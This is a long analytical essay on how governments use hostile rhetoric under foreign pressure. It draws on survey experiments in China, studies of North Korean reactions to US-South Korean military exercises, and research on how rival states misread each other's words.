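### Explicit threats and bluster

A rival would have little reason to believe a threat that a government could drop without consequence. The political scientist James Fearon argued in the 1990s that leaders often can't back down so freely, because citizens punish a leader who makes a public threat and then abandons it. This punishment, which political scientists call an audience cost, gives the rival a reason to believe the threat. As Wong (2026) explains in *Forecasting the use of force*, later researchers extended the argument to autocracies,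 while others came to think that autocracies often bluster, making threats they don't intend to carry out.

Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019) tested both ideas in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*. They ran two survey experiments in China to measure how government statements in territorial and maritime disputes affected citizens' approval of their government's performance. One experiment described a hypothetical dispute, and the other selectively reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, as audience cost theory predicts. But they approved of vague threats even when the government did not act on them.

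Weiss and Dafoe also found that two other kinds of language raised approval. One justified restraint now by promising success later, and the other recalled a shared history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers. Weiss's *Public Opinion and Escalation in the East and South China Sea* dates this history, known in China as the "national humiliation", from the 1840s to the 1940s. A Chinese official who brings up the Opium Wars in a dispute over a reef may therefore have a sound domestic reason to do so, regardless of his views on the United States.

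In survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that empty threats and commitments exposed the government to substantial disapproval because respondents worried about damage to China's international reputation. This seems to contradict the finding that people like bluster. The most likely explanation is that citizens can only tell that a government has broken its word if its threat was specific, though differences between the scenarios could also be responsible.

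All these surveys asked people in an authoritarian state to judge their own government, so some respondents may have been guarded. That would make the overall level of approval unreliable. It matters less for comparisons between versions of the story, since respondents had much the same reason for caution whichever version they read.

Some invented numbers show why a government might prefer to be vague. Suppose it has no intention of fighting. Bluster gains it *b* in approval and has no effect on the rival. An explicit threat gains it *v* if the rival backs down, which happens with probability *q*, and costs it *c* if the rival calls its bluff. The explicit threat is the better choice only if

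*qv* − (1 − *q*)*c* > *b*, or *q* > (*b* + *c*) / (*v* + *c*).

With *b* = 2, *v* = 10 and *c* = 6, the government needs at least an even chance that the rival will back down. If the public becomes less forgiving and *c* rises to 14, it needs at least a two-thirds chance. A stricter public therefore makes explicit threats rarer and more believable. It also pushes governments that don't want to fight towards vague language, so bluster can increase while the danger of war stays the same or falls.

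Governments can also use hostile words in place of action. Retaliation may be expensive, and a weaker state may be unable to retaliate in kind. If a stern but vague statement satisfies most of the public's demand for toughness, the government can avoid the expense. In November 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but left its mineral curbs suspended. This fits the explanation, though the ministry may also have been bargaining.

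### Whether pressure rallies the public

Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, argue that leaders who invoke a provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act, whether the provocation is hypothetical, remembered, exaggerated or real. Many people assume instead that foreign pressure makes citizens rally round their government. If it always did, leaders would have little to fear from an angry public and could speak or stay silent as they pleased.

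The evidence comes from two survey experiments in China and a quasi-experiment involving US naval patrols in the South China Sea. A quasi-experiment uses an event that the researchers didn't control. If people interviewed just before and just after a patrol are otherwise alike, a difference in their answers is probably due to the patrol. In all three studies, incidents that people could see as provocative increased the pressure on the Chinese government to respond.

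In a talk on related surveys of Chinese internet users, Weiss reported that approval of the government dipped after the American patrols of 27 October 2015 and 30 January 2016. Disapproval also rose when respondents read reminders that the United States had sent B-52 bombers through China's air defence identification zone, where China asks foreign aircraft to identify themselves. The patrol evidence covers only two events, and other news on those days could have affected the answers. But the experiments found a similar effect, and other news is less likely to explain it because the researchers controlled what each respondent read.

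These results explain why a government might answer with hostile words, but they also show that doing so is risky. A leader who denounces a patrol as an outrage may gain some approval for sounding tough. He also reminds the public of the patrol, and they may then want him to do something about it.

Fear may have little to do with this kind of public anger. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang used survey experiments to study provocation, in which a threat or attack makes its target more determined to resist. They found strong evidence that provocation happens and weaker evidence that it comes from concerns about honour, vengeance and reputation. Hostility caused by an insult can be reactive too. But reassuring insulted people that nobody means to attack them would not address the insult, and some might stay angry after the measure was lifted.

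Economic pressure is less vivid than naval patrols and bombers, and may work differently. In *Are sanctions pushing Russians to 'rally around the flag'?*, published by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, Frye (2017) tested the effect of Western sanctions on support for the Russian government. He asked one group for its opinion without mentioning sanctions, and reminded two others of either the American or the European sanctions before asking. Average support in the reminded groups was 3.40 and 3.46, slightly lower than in the group that got no reminder. He repeated the survey with 1,600 respondents, and average support among those who got no reminder was 3.59. He reported in an article for the Kennan Institute, a Washington centre for the study of Russia, that the reminders made no real difference in either survey.

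Frye found little sign that sanctions had turned Russians against their leaders either. In his later journal article, *Economic sanctions and public opinion*, he added that some groups did withdraw support, and that information about sanctions made people like the sanctioning side less. Respondents reacted more strongly to the annexation of Crimea, the reason for the sanctions, than to the sanctions. Someone who saw Russian opinion shift after 2014 could therefore easily mistake an effect of the annexation for an effect of the sanctions.

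The Russian result is good evidence that sanctions don't automatically rally people behind their government. But sanctions had been in the news since 2014, so most respondents learned nothing new from a reminder. The experiment therefore can't show how Russians reacted when the sanctions were first imposed, which is when official denunciations tend to be loudest. And if sanctions damage the reputation of the state imposing them without improving the target government's, the target's officials have a receptive audience for attacks on that state even without a rally.

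### Warnings and appeals to foreign audiences

Domestic anger can also strengthen a leader's position in foreign negotiations, because he can say that his people would never accept a concession, much as an American president can point to Congress. Weiss drew this comparison in testimony to a congressional commission, *China's Maritime Disputes in the East and South China Seas* (2013). She quoted Deng Xiaoping, who told Japanese officials in 1987 that young Chinese reacted strongly to relations with Japan, and that any further difficulties would become impossible to explain to the people.

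Any government can claim that its people are furious. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss, 2013) explains how an authoritarian government might make the claim believable. Protests in such states are risky and repressing them is damaging, so foreigners can learn something from whether the government allows or stifles one. A government that lets an anti-foreign crowd gather takes a risk that a speech would not involve. If it stifles the protest, it may be preparing to compromise.

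Chubb (2026) argues in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* that public anger can strengthen a warning even when leaders are secure and allow no street protests. Vivid outpourings of hostility draw foreign attention to a threat. When the state visibly keeps that hostility under control, it also assures the rival that backing down will bring peace. Chubb's main case is the 2012 crisis over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. He argues that a wave of online nationalism helped deter the Philippines from resisting China's seizure of the shoal.

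The same tactic may work badly elsewhere. Asia Society describes a 2022 survey experiment among citizens of 11 countries in the region, including Australia, Singapore and the Philippines, in which invoking Chinese public anger was more likely to provoke people than to deter them. A government that has to send ships to a reef may be more cautious than citizens answering a questionnaire, so both results could be right. If so, a government might win the immediate dispute with a hostile warning but make the foreign public more supportive of containment.

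Hostile words may do even worse with bystanders. Mattingly and Sundquist (2021), in *When Does Online Public Diplomacy Succeed?*, showed Indian citizens randomly assigned real Twitter messages from Chinese diplomats, just before and after a deadly clash on the border between the two countries. They conclude that messages about aid and friendship work even during an escalating conflict, while criticism of rivals can backfire. India is a party to the border dispute, so more distant countries might respond differently. But if attacks on rivals tend to put foreigners off, a diplomat who keeps making them may be addressing his superiors at home, or may have misjudged his audience.

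### Counting threats in official Chinese

Surveys show how audiences react to hostile words, but researchers have to code large numbers of official texts to find out when governments use them. Wong did this for Chinese statements about Taiwan from 2016 to 2022, using the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Other Chinese outlets have to follow the line that it and Xinhua set.

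Wong compiled a list of 19 phrases that imply punishment without naming an action or a date. The starting point was the word for "consequences", taken from an earlier experiment in which a Chinese leader warns that Japan must be "held fully responsible for the consequences arising therefrom". Wong collected more than two million articles, kept only those on foreign affairs, and trained a computer model on them to find words that appear in similar contexts. This produced 1,160 candidates, which Wong and two assistants narrowed to the final list. "Respond with force" was left out because it was too explicit. An article's score is the percentage of its words that belong to these phrases, and the highest score among 1,111 articles about Taiwan was 2.06.

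Wong compared these scores with a database of daily events, counting only the most severe category, the use of force. A one-point rise in the score multiplied the odds of an escalation the next day by 2.7, even after Wong allowed for threats on earlier days and for an escalation the day before. If bluster served to excuse inaction, more implicit threats should have meant fewer escalations.

A one-point rise is very large, since the highest-scoring article scored only about two. By the same estimate, a rise of a tenth of a point increases the odds by only about 10%. Wong also gave a score of zero to every day without a relevant article, which must have been at least 1,446 of the 2,557 days, so some of the pattern may reflect whether Taiwan was in the news that day. The study still makes it hard to dismiss Chinese threats towards Taiwan as noise. It is less clear that the threats committed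 leaders to act, since leaders who had already decided on a show of force might have had the newspaper prepare the public for it.

The containment question is instead whether pressure leads to hostile words. Wong's main model doesn't include what Washington or Taipei did beforehand, so an American arms sale or official visit might have caused both the threats and the escalation. Testing whether pressure has this effect would mean scoring the hostility of Chinese foreign ministry briefings day by day, dating foreign sanctions and criticism separately, and checking whether the wording became harsher after them. Researchers would need to separate prepared statements from answers to questions, because journalists ask about new measures as soon as they appear. They would also need to know how hostile the language was on ordinary days.

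*Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* examined more than 800,000 Weibo posts by Chinese state-affiliated outlets and found that derogatory material about foreign rivals was consistently prevalent. Drawing on a survey experiment, the paper argues that such material turns people against democratic reform by making liberal systems look frightening, without necessarily increasing support for the government. A regime could want that effect whether or not anyone was trying to contain it. Because hostile material is so common, some will follow any foreign measure by coincidence, and an analyst who looks only at the days after a sanction will overestimate how much of it the sanction caused.

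### When pressure produces silence or softer speech

The provocation experiments suggest one reason for a government to say nothing. If publicising an injury makes citizens demand a response, a government that can't or won't respond is better off keeping the injury out of the news. This is easier with a secret reconnaissance flight than with an export ban that foreign newspapers have already reported, and easier where the state controls the press. Silence from an authoritarian government is therefore especially weak evidence that it doesn't mind.

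A government may also soften its rhetoric because it wants an agreement. It then has to justify the change to people who have heard for years that the rival is wicked. Quek and Johnston's *Can China Back Down?* reports a 2015 survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. The results suggest that Chinese leaders could calm the public by invoking China's peaceful identity, stressing the harm a conflict would do to the country's development, or accepting mediation by the United Nations. Promises of future success, which raised approval in Weiss and Dafoe's surveys, would presumably help too.

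As Kennan warned about Moscow, a government can soften its speech without changing its aims. It may have decided to wait until it is stronger. By promising its own people success later, it can tell them it is waiting while sounding reasonable to foreigners.

Quek and Johnston also list the strategy of threatening Japan with economic sanctions instead of force. A foreign official would probably take such a threat as an escalation, although the leader who made it might be looking for a way out of a war.

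## North Korean rhetoric and the US-South Korean military exercises

The United States and South Korea have held regular joint military exercises since 1976, and North Korea routinely denounces them as rehearsals for an invasion. The exercises are an unusually good test of whether pressure provokes hostile rhetoric, because most of them take place every year whatever North Korea has been saying, whereas governments often impose sanctions because relations are already bad. The exercises also range from moving troops, ships and aircraft around the peninsula to simulating a war on computers. North Korea's state news agency, KCNA, publishes almost every day, so researchers can compare its language in weeks with and without exercises.

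The test has two weaknesses. The main exercises fall in the same months each year, so a study could mistake the effect of some other seasonal event for theirs. The allies also hold a few exercises in response to North Korean attacks, and in those cases hostility led to the exercise. In July 2010, for example, they held one after the North sank the Cheonan, a South Korean warship.

North Korean leaders have sometimes seemed sincerely angry about the exercises. D'Orazio's *War Games* (2012) repeats an American official's account of a 1993 visit to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung's voice quivered and his hands shook as he discussed Team Spirit, the largest of them. But Kim also had something to gain by objecting. According to KEI's *One Piece of a Larger Puzzle*, the allies suspended Team Spirit in 1992 and again from 1994 to 1996, during negotiations over North Korea's nuclear programme.

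### Weekly counts of words and deeds

D'Orazio tested whether North Korea becomes more hostile around the exercises. He used a database in which a computer program had recorded who did what to whom, and when, in 6.5 million news stories. For every week from 1998 to 2010, he added up North Korea's hostile acts and statements towards the United States and South Korea. The statements included demands, protests and threats, and the acts ranged from displays of force to fighting. He then compared the weeks of an exercise, the two weeks before it and the two weeks after it with the rest of the year.

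None of his six estimates for rhetoric was statistically significant. His coefficients imply that hostile statements towards the United States were about 22% more frequent in exercise weeks, and those towards South Korea about 1% less frequent. Field exercises didn't draw noticeably more hostile statements than computer-simulated ones.

The results for hostile acts are less clear. Those towards the United States were about 59% more frequent during exercises, and those towards South Korea were about 71% more frequent in the two weeks beforehand. Around the more intense exercises, both were more than twice as frequent. D'Orazio gives these results little weight because his ten other estimates were not significant. He used a lenient threshold, at which about one estimate in twelve would appear significant by chance, but the increase in acts towards South Korea before exercises is nearly three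 times its standard error and so is unlikely to be due to chance. North Korea often responds to the exercises by putting its forces on alert or holding its own, which may explain some of the increase.

D'Orazio concludes that the exercises do not systematically increase North Korea's hostile words or deeds. His evidence supports this better for words than for deeds, but even for words it doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. Given the standard error on the 22% figure, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 5% fall to a 58% rise.

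He thinks that Pyongyang does react to the exercises, but that it reacts with hostility to so many things that its reaction to an exercise doesn't stand out. Suppose one government makes 40 hostile statements in an average week, give or take ten, and another makes two. If an exercise provokes five more from each, the increase will be obvious only in the second.

### Relations before the exercises

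*DPRK provocations and US-ROK Military Exercises* (Cha, Lee and Lim, 2016) is a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. For each year from 2005 to 2016, Cha, Lee and Lim listed friendly and hostile exchanges between North Korea and the United States before the spring and August exercises, then checked what happened during and after them.

The study found that the exercises had a "null effect". When relations were good beforehand, they generally stayed good. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to close its nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. The allies held their spring exercise in March, and international inspectors confirmed the closure in July. In 2008 an American envoy met North Korean officials in New York on the last day of the August exercise. Trouble was more likely to follow an exercise when relations were already bad. In 2009 North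 Korea announced a rocket launch before the spring exercise, launched the rocket two weeks after the exercise ended, and tested a nuclear device in May.

These studies mainly concern relations and provocations such as missile tests. Hostile rhetoric is one of the negative exchanges used to rate a year as good or bad, but the studies did not measure whether the rhetoric itself increased. The finding that the exercises don't provoke North Korea therefore doesn't show whether they lead to more hostile rhetoric.

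Beyond Parallel's *U.S.-ROK Exercises Do Not Provoke North Korea*, a summary from the same CSIS project, reports that the state of relations beforehand is a better indicator of provocations than the exercises are. That makes sense, since a government that is negotiating has reason to avoid provocations. But the comparison may hide some of the exercises' effect. The period before the spring exercises includes the two weeks in which D'Orazio found more hostile acts towards South Korea. If North Korea also becomes more hostile towards the United States as an exercise approaches, this method counts that hostility as bad prior relations and uses it to predict later provocations, when it is itself an effect of the exercise.

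Cha and colleagues also report that North Korea can be hostile to one ally while cooperating with the other. In 2008 it kept negotiating with Washington while quarrelling with the South Korean president, Lee Myung-bak. They add that the length of an exercise matters for provocations during it. This seems to conflict with the null effect, but a longer exercise will contain more provocations even if they happen at random.

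Other analysts at CSIS reached a different conclusion. *Exactly How Provocative are U.S.-ROK Military Exercises?* describes two missiles that North Korea fired a few hours before one year's spring exercises began, and argues that the timing was hardly a coincidence. It says the North tends to respond with both rhetoric and military action. One case can't establish a pattern, but a coder who looks only at the general state of relations might miss this kind of reaction.

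### Stronger reactions to more threatening exercises

*Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula* (Bernhardt and Sukin, 2021) nearly contradicts both earlier studies. Bernhardt and Sukin used new data for 1997 to 2016 and found more threatening propaganda and more provocations around the exercises. The reactions were stronger when the exercises were large, involved troops in the field or practised combat. The summary in Bernhardt's dissertation, *The causes and consequences of joint military exercises*, attributes the intensity of the response to the severity of the threat.

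They conclude that North Korea regards the exercises as a serious threat to its security. This is the best evidence that its rhetoric is partly reactive. Its spokesmen distinguish field exercises from computer simulations, which they would have little reason to do if they were only repeating stock phrases.

But a greedy state would react in proportion too, so this doesn't show that North Korea is only afraid. The allies may also hold larger exercises when tensions are already rising, which could explain some of the association. This is less likely for exercises planned as part of an annual programme.

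### Why the results differ

All three studies report that North Korea complains about the exercises. Their findings differ on whether the complaints go beyond its usual hostility, partly because the studies measured different things.

| | Years | Outcome | How the study treats exercises | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D'Orazio** | 1998–2010 | Weekly counts of hostile statements and acts in news reports | Field and ad hoc exercises separated from simulations | No significant rise in words, some signs of a rise in deeds |
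| **Cha and colleagues** | 2005–2016 | State of relations, and provocations | Spring and August exercises | No effect, and prior relations predict better |
| **Bernhardt and Sukin** | 1997–2016 | Threatening propaganda, and provocations | Graded by the threat they pose | More of both, especially around threatening exercises |

D'Orazio counted how often North Korea made hostile statements, giving a mild protest the same weight as a nuclear threat. If KCNA replaces complaints with threats during an exercise, his count stays the same, while a study of threatening propaganda would show a change. His figures also depend on what foreign journalists chose to report. Journalists pay more attention to North Korea during exercises, which should have made an increase easier to find. He found none, which is therefore slightly stronger evidence that hostile statements don't become more frequent during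 exercises.

The period covered by D'Orazio's data also matters. According to Beyond Parallel, North Korea carried out an average of 1.7 major provocations a year from 1994 to 2008 and nine a year from 2009 to 2016. D'Orazio's data include only the first two years of the later period.

Even researchers who count threats directly can get very different totals. Counting only extreme language gives 302 threats against the United States, South Korea and Japan in KCNA's English-language articles from 1997 to 2006, or about one every 12 days. Using a computer model to sort whole articles by topic gives an average of 11 threats a week between 1996 and 2018. The periods differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the definition of a threat. The narrower count leaves out the word "imperialist", for instance, which KCNA uses often. A Wilson Center paper describes much of the content of North Korean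 media as routine propaganda, perhaps even meaningless noise. A definition that includes more of this noise makes the usual level of hostility look higher and any response to an exercise look smaller by comparison.

I would give more weight to Bernhardt and Sukin's result on rhetoric, because their study covers more years and distinguishes exercises by how threatening they are.

 It also fits what D'Orazio found for deeds, which is that the clearest increases came around the more intense exercises.

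None of the three studies can show how hostile North Korea would be if the exercises ended for good, because they compare weeks or months within a period when the exercises took place every year. A government that expects another exercise in August may stay angry all spring, and that anger becomes part of the baseline researchers use to measure the August reaction. The exercises could therefore cause a good deal of North Korea's hostility without a sharp rise when they take place.

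### Negotiations and weapons tests

KCNA's extreme language between 1997 and 2006 varied more with diplomacy than with exercises. It became less frequent during the Sunshine Policy, South Korea's programme of aid and summits, and during the Six-Party Talks on the North's nuclear weapons. Considered separately, the Six-Party Talks accounted for 49% of the variation in this language and American-led exercises for 7%. The 49% figure may be inflated, because the talks began in 2003 and the language was becoming less common over the decade anyway. Exercises were still associated with a small but statistically significant increase in extreme language, which is closer to Bernhardt and Sukin's result than to D'Orazio's.

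American military operations elsewhere, and speeches that seemed to prepare for them, coincided with a larger increase in hostile North Korean rhetoric than the exercises did. When the United States invaded Iraq, North Korea became more belligerent. Its leaders may have feared that they were next and wanted to look ready to fight.

The same language had no significant relationship with North Korea's own provocations. In the broader count for 1996 to 2018, however, more threats were associated with a higher likelihood of missile tests and other provocations. The extreme insults that foreigners remember may be a poorer guide to North Korea's plans than the total number of threats.

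Softer rhetoric did not mean that North Korea was restraining its weapons programme either. It made decisive progress towards a nuclear arsenal in the same decade that negotiations were calming its rhetoric. It may have softened its language to gain time, or it may have wanted both an agreement and a bomb in case the agreement failed.

### What happened after June 2018

*Deterrence and Restraint* (2021) recounts that Donald Trump called for a halt to the US-South Korean "war games" after meeting Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018, describing them as "very provocative" and "very expensive". 38 North's *North Korea Rebuilds Anti-American Rhetoric and Education* (2026) searched 145,381 articles from KCNA, North Korea's state news agency, for the standard Korean term for "American imperialists". The term appeared on 306 of 363 publication days in 2017, or 84%. That share fell to 16% in 2018,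 and the term appeared on two days in 2019, five in 2020 and four in 2021.

Much of the fall must have come before Trump called for the halt, so the halt can't explain all of it. The term appeared on 16% of days in 2018, or about 58 days. Even if all of them came before the summit on 12 June, that is only about 36% of the days in that part of the year, less than half the rate of 2017. The allies had already given some relief by postponing one exercise, Foal Eagle, but preparation for the summit seems a more likely explanation than relief. 38 North's analysis is also that KCNA was making room for diplomacy.

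But diplomacy doesn't fully explain the pattern. The term stayed rare for almost three years after the 2019 Hanoi summit ended without an agreement. 38 North suggests that isolation during the pandemic gave the government little reason to revive it. Anti-American military propaganda resumed in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and closer ties with Moscow may have made restraint less useful.

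Larger exercises probably contributed to the harsher rhetoric of 2023. That year the American broadcaster VOA reported harsher language in North Korea's foreign-facing and domestic outlets, along with KCNA's claim that 1.4 million young people had volunteered for the army in three days. NK News, a specialist outlet, judged that the campaign was a reaction to large US-South Korean drills. Even so, KCNA used the term for "American imperialists" on only 28% of days that year, a third of the 2017 rate.

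Propaganda inside North Korea changed less. In *Rodong Sinmun*, the main domestic daily, the phrase "anti-American education" almost disappeared after Hanoi, but coverage of "class education", which teaches people to hate the country's enemies, stayed above 80% of its earlier level. Party lecture materials from late 2018 still called the United States imperialist and South Korea its colony, according to a single source. If this is right, the leadership used more hostile language with party members than with foreigners, so its softer language abroad was at least partly instrumental.

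### The shortened exercise of August 2026

The allies made a more isolated concession in 2026. *South Korea urges North to halt ‘derogatory remarks’* (Khaliq, 2026) reports that on 16 August Trump ordered the Pentagon to cut that year's Ulchi Freedom Shield exercise from 11 days to five, citing his relationship with Kim Jong Un. Three days later Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said the drills were still provocative despite the cut, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea shrugs off Trump's scaled-back drills with South Korea* (2026). On 20 August North Korea fired at least ten short-range missiles, and within hours Kim Yo Jong mocked Seoul for losing a war game it liked so much.

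The concession did not quieten her, but it was a weak test of whether relief works, because the exercise was still under way when she spoke and Trump could restore the full version the following year. She also treated the two allies differently. She called relations between Kim and Trump "excellent", although she said American policy remained hostile. She accused the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, of "double-dealing" because he welcomed the cut while promising to strengthen his country's defences. Cha and colleagues noticed a similar split in 2008.

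Her statement may also have been a move in a negotiation. 38 North's *Kim Yo Jong's Discourse as Signaling* (2026) describes a type of statement meant to stop foreigners from mistaking North Korean restraint for an opening to talks. Kommersant's *Сестра Ким Чен Ына* (2026), a Russian report, quotes her as saying in August that Washington would not get the answer it wanted if it presented the cut as a "goodwill gesture". A government that expects further concessions has good reason not to sound grateful for a small one. North Korea also had little anti-American language left to reduce, since KCNA had used the term for "American imperialists" on only 4% of its first 98 publication days that year.

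### Reactive words and lasting aims

North Korea's hostility is probably both reactive and intrinsic. Its reactions to threatening exercises suggest real concern about an attack, and the near disappearance of KCNA's favourite epithet shows that much of its public hostility depends on circumstances. But the government kept teaching its citizens to regard the United States as an enemy while it negotiated, and it kept its nuclear weapons. Kommersant reports that in June 2026 Kim Yo Jong said the North would never give up its status as a nuclear state. Fear or ambition might explain this position, but changing the exercise schedule seems unlikely to reverse it soon.

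The allies can therefore expect somewhat fewer threats if they scale back the exercises, mainly when the North also wants to negotiate. They would be unwise to conclude from fewer threats that the North's aims have changed, or from continued abuse that the exercises don't matter. The long suspensions of the 1990s and 2018 coincided with nuclear diplomacy, so it is hard to separate the effect of suspending the exercises from that of the talks. The August 2026 cut came without an agreement, but it removed only six days from one exercise.

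## How the containing side misreads hostile words

When Kim Yo Jong called the shortened exercise of August 2026 provocative, officials in Washington and Seoul had to decide whether the complaint reflected her government's fear, a bargaining tactic or a settled hatred of the United States. Observers in this position tend to guess in predictable ways, and their guess affects how they interpret the rival's next actions.

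### Character and circumstances

Psychologists call explanations of someone's behaviour attributions, which are dispositional if they cite the person's character and situational if they cite the circumstances. People often put too much weight on character, a habit called correspondence bias. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes experiments in which Americans knew that a speaker had been paid to argue for a position but still assumed that he believed it. A foreign ministry spokesman is in much the same situation, because his job is to deliver the ministry's line.

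People judge their own side more leniently than their rivals. Abbe repeats Jervis's example of the 1967 truce in Vietnam, when American officials saw North Vietnamese forces in the south as evidence of aggressive intentions. The United States was also sending in more troops and supplies at the time, but the officials did not acknowledge that Hanoi could draw the same conclusion about the United States. Both sides often have this bias. Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, reported in 1961 after visiting the Soviet Union that the Russians' distorted picture of America was "curiously similar" to the American picture of Russia.

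The containing side has a particular reason to blame the rival's character for hostile words. The most obvious alternative explanation is its own restrictions, and accepting that means accepting some responsibility for the hostility. The rival's character may still be the right explanation, but the containing side is biased if it adopts that explanation before checking what else could have produced the words.

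### Dulles and the inherent bad faith model

These experiments capture a single judgment, but a statesman may hold the same view of a rival for years. In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), the political scientist Ole Holsti studied how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, viewed the Soviet Union. Holsti collected 434 documents, including speeches, press conferences and congressional testimony. He coded 3,584 statements in which Dulles judged how hostile Soviet policy was, how strong the country was, how well its policies were succeeding, or how good or bad the country was in general. Holsti could then check which of these judgments changed together.

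When Dulles saw Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to see the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, and his general opinion of it hardly changed. For example, when Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and suggested that the men might be more dangerous making weapons than standing guard.

Holsti called this way of thinking the inherent bad faith model. An observer who holds it presumes that the rival is hostile whatever it does. He takes hostile words as confirmation and friendly ones as a sign of weakness or a trick. He can therefore learn nothing from the relief test. If the rival's language softens after a concession, he concludes that the earlier pressure was working and should continue. If it stays harsh, he takes that as proof that concessions are useless.

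Dulles may have been right about the troops, since Khrushchev did want to save money and was coming to rely more on nuclear weapons. But Dulles would probably have given the same explanation if Khrushchev had been trying to improve relations. Holsti's counts also come from public statements, and Dulles wanted Congress to keep paying for defence, so he had a reason to belittle Soviet concessions whatever he privately thought of them.

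About twenty years later, Douglas Stuart and Harvey Starr reconsidered the model by comparing Dulles with John F. Kennedy and Henry Kissinger. They found that it fitted Dulles much better than Kissinger, whose opinion of the Soviet Union changed with what he saw it doing. All three men faced the same rival, so the rivalry alone can't explain why Dulles was so rigid. But Kissinger dealt with Moscow during détente, when it had more to offer, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from personality.

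### Power and the sense of threat

The containing side is usually the stronger one. Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* that strength makes it feel less safe, though most theories of international relations imply the opposite. On this account, people who feel powerful depend less on others and so pay them less attention. They rely on gut feelings and existing beliefs, both of which tend to exaggerate threats.

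In May 2024, Pomeroy asked 1,434 American adults to imagine leading a country whose neighbour might be developing nuclear weapons. All were told that the neighbour's motives were unclear and that, if it built the weapons, there was a 10% chance it would eventually use them to attack. Some participants led a country much stronger than the neighbour, some an equal one and some a much weaker one. Leaders of the strong country agreed more than leaders of the weak one that the neighbour probably had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. They were also more confident in their judgement of the threat, and their support for attacking the nuclear sites was 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale. An earlier experiment with 880 adults in Beijing also found that power raised threat perception slightly. The effect was larger among people who already thought other countries had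 aggressive intentions towards China.

The American experiment is better evidence for the effect than for Pomeroy's explanation. The strong country had a 90% chance of stopping the neighbour's programme by force, and the weak one a 5% chance. Pomeroy treats agreement that "it would be better to take risky military action now" as a sign of intuitive thinking. Someone with a 90% chance of success could reach that view by careful calculation, and might then exaggerate the neighbour's hostility to justify the attack.

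Pomeroy also reanalysed a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite in Moscow, including officials, legislators, officers and journalists. Those who thought Russia had become stronger and more influential were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. The association remained after Pomeroy controlled for membership of United Russia, the ruling party. But the Russian government has long claimed both that Putin restored the country's strength and that the West wants to hold it down. People who trust the government would tend to agree with both claims, even if neither belief caused the other. Party membership is only a rough measure of that trust.

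For American officials, the evidence comes from the State Department's published records of Cold War foreign policy, which run to 300 volumes and more than 142 million words. A computer model placed words close together if they appeared in similar contexts. Terms for a Soviet, Chinese or Viet Cong threat were closer to terms for American strength than to terms for American weakness. Many of the documents were once secret, so propaganda is unlikely to be the only cause. But the subject matter may explain part of the pattern, because the strength terms include variants of "capable", "capacity" and "able", which one would expect in any memorandum about what two armed forces can do to each other.

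Pomeroy's participants were judging a weapons programme, so the study doesn't directly show that strong states misread hostile words. It does give some reason to doubt that a government will become calmer about a rival's denunciations as containment succeeds. The theory is also in tension with the spiral model. If power makes leaders fearful, a restriction that weakens a rival should make its leaders less fearful, but the spiral model predicts that it will make them more fearful. Both effects could operate at once, with the insult or danger of the restriction frightening leaders while their loss of power makes them more attentive.

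Career pressures may push judgments in the same direction. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy and national security professionals about China and surveyed nearly 500. Opinions varied more than talk of a rigid Washington consensus suggests, but many respondents perceived groupthink or what they called "hawkflation". If experts do sound more hawkish than they are, ministers will hear a more hostile interpretation of Beijing's statements than the experts believe.

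### Seeing the dispute from the other side

An obvious remedy is to ask officials to imagine how the rival sees a dispute. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this in parallel survey experiments in the United States and China, using confrontations in the South China Sea and near Hawaii. According to Abbe, respondents in both countries saw their own side's actions as defensive and the other side's as offensive. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

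Some respondents first had to consider how the other side saw the situation. Americans who did this became more willing to answer de-escalation with de-escalation. Chinese respondents became more inclined to escalate, because they saw the other side's de-escalation as weakness. People probably build a rival's perspective from what they already believe about the rival. Someone who thinks the United States is aggressive will imagine an aggressive American government, which would presumably back down only if it had to.

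Kertzer, Brutger and Quek conclude that scholars have overstated the benefits of perspective-taking, which can backfire when people feel their identity or goals are threatened. They could not assign nationality at random, so something other than prior beliefs might explain the difference between the two countries. The data also date from 2016. The share of Americans who called China an enemy reached 42% in 2024, and Abbe thinks Americans might now respond more like the Chinese participants did. American opinion of China has improved a little since, however.

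The result is a problem for one of Abbe's broader claims, that East Asians are readier than Americans to explain behaviour by circumstances. In news reports of murders, for instance, Chinese journalists wrote more about the killer's situation, while American journalists wrote more about his personality. This habit may help people understand a stranger, but it did not lead Chinese respondents to make allowances for the United States.

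*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of American and Chinese data that has not been peer-reviewed, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. This conflicts with the Chinese result, but pooling the two countries' data could hide a difference between them. The paper also finds that nationalism predicted hawkishness more strongly among people who saw the rival as hostile, which fits better with the findings of Kertzer and his colleagues.

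Quek and Mark Bell tested other prompts in surveys of Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded respondents of four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the dilemma affects both sides. According to the abstract on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, the reminders did not readily reduce the sense of threat.

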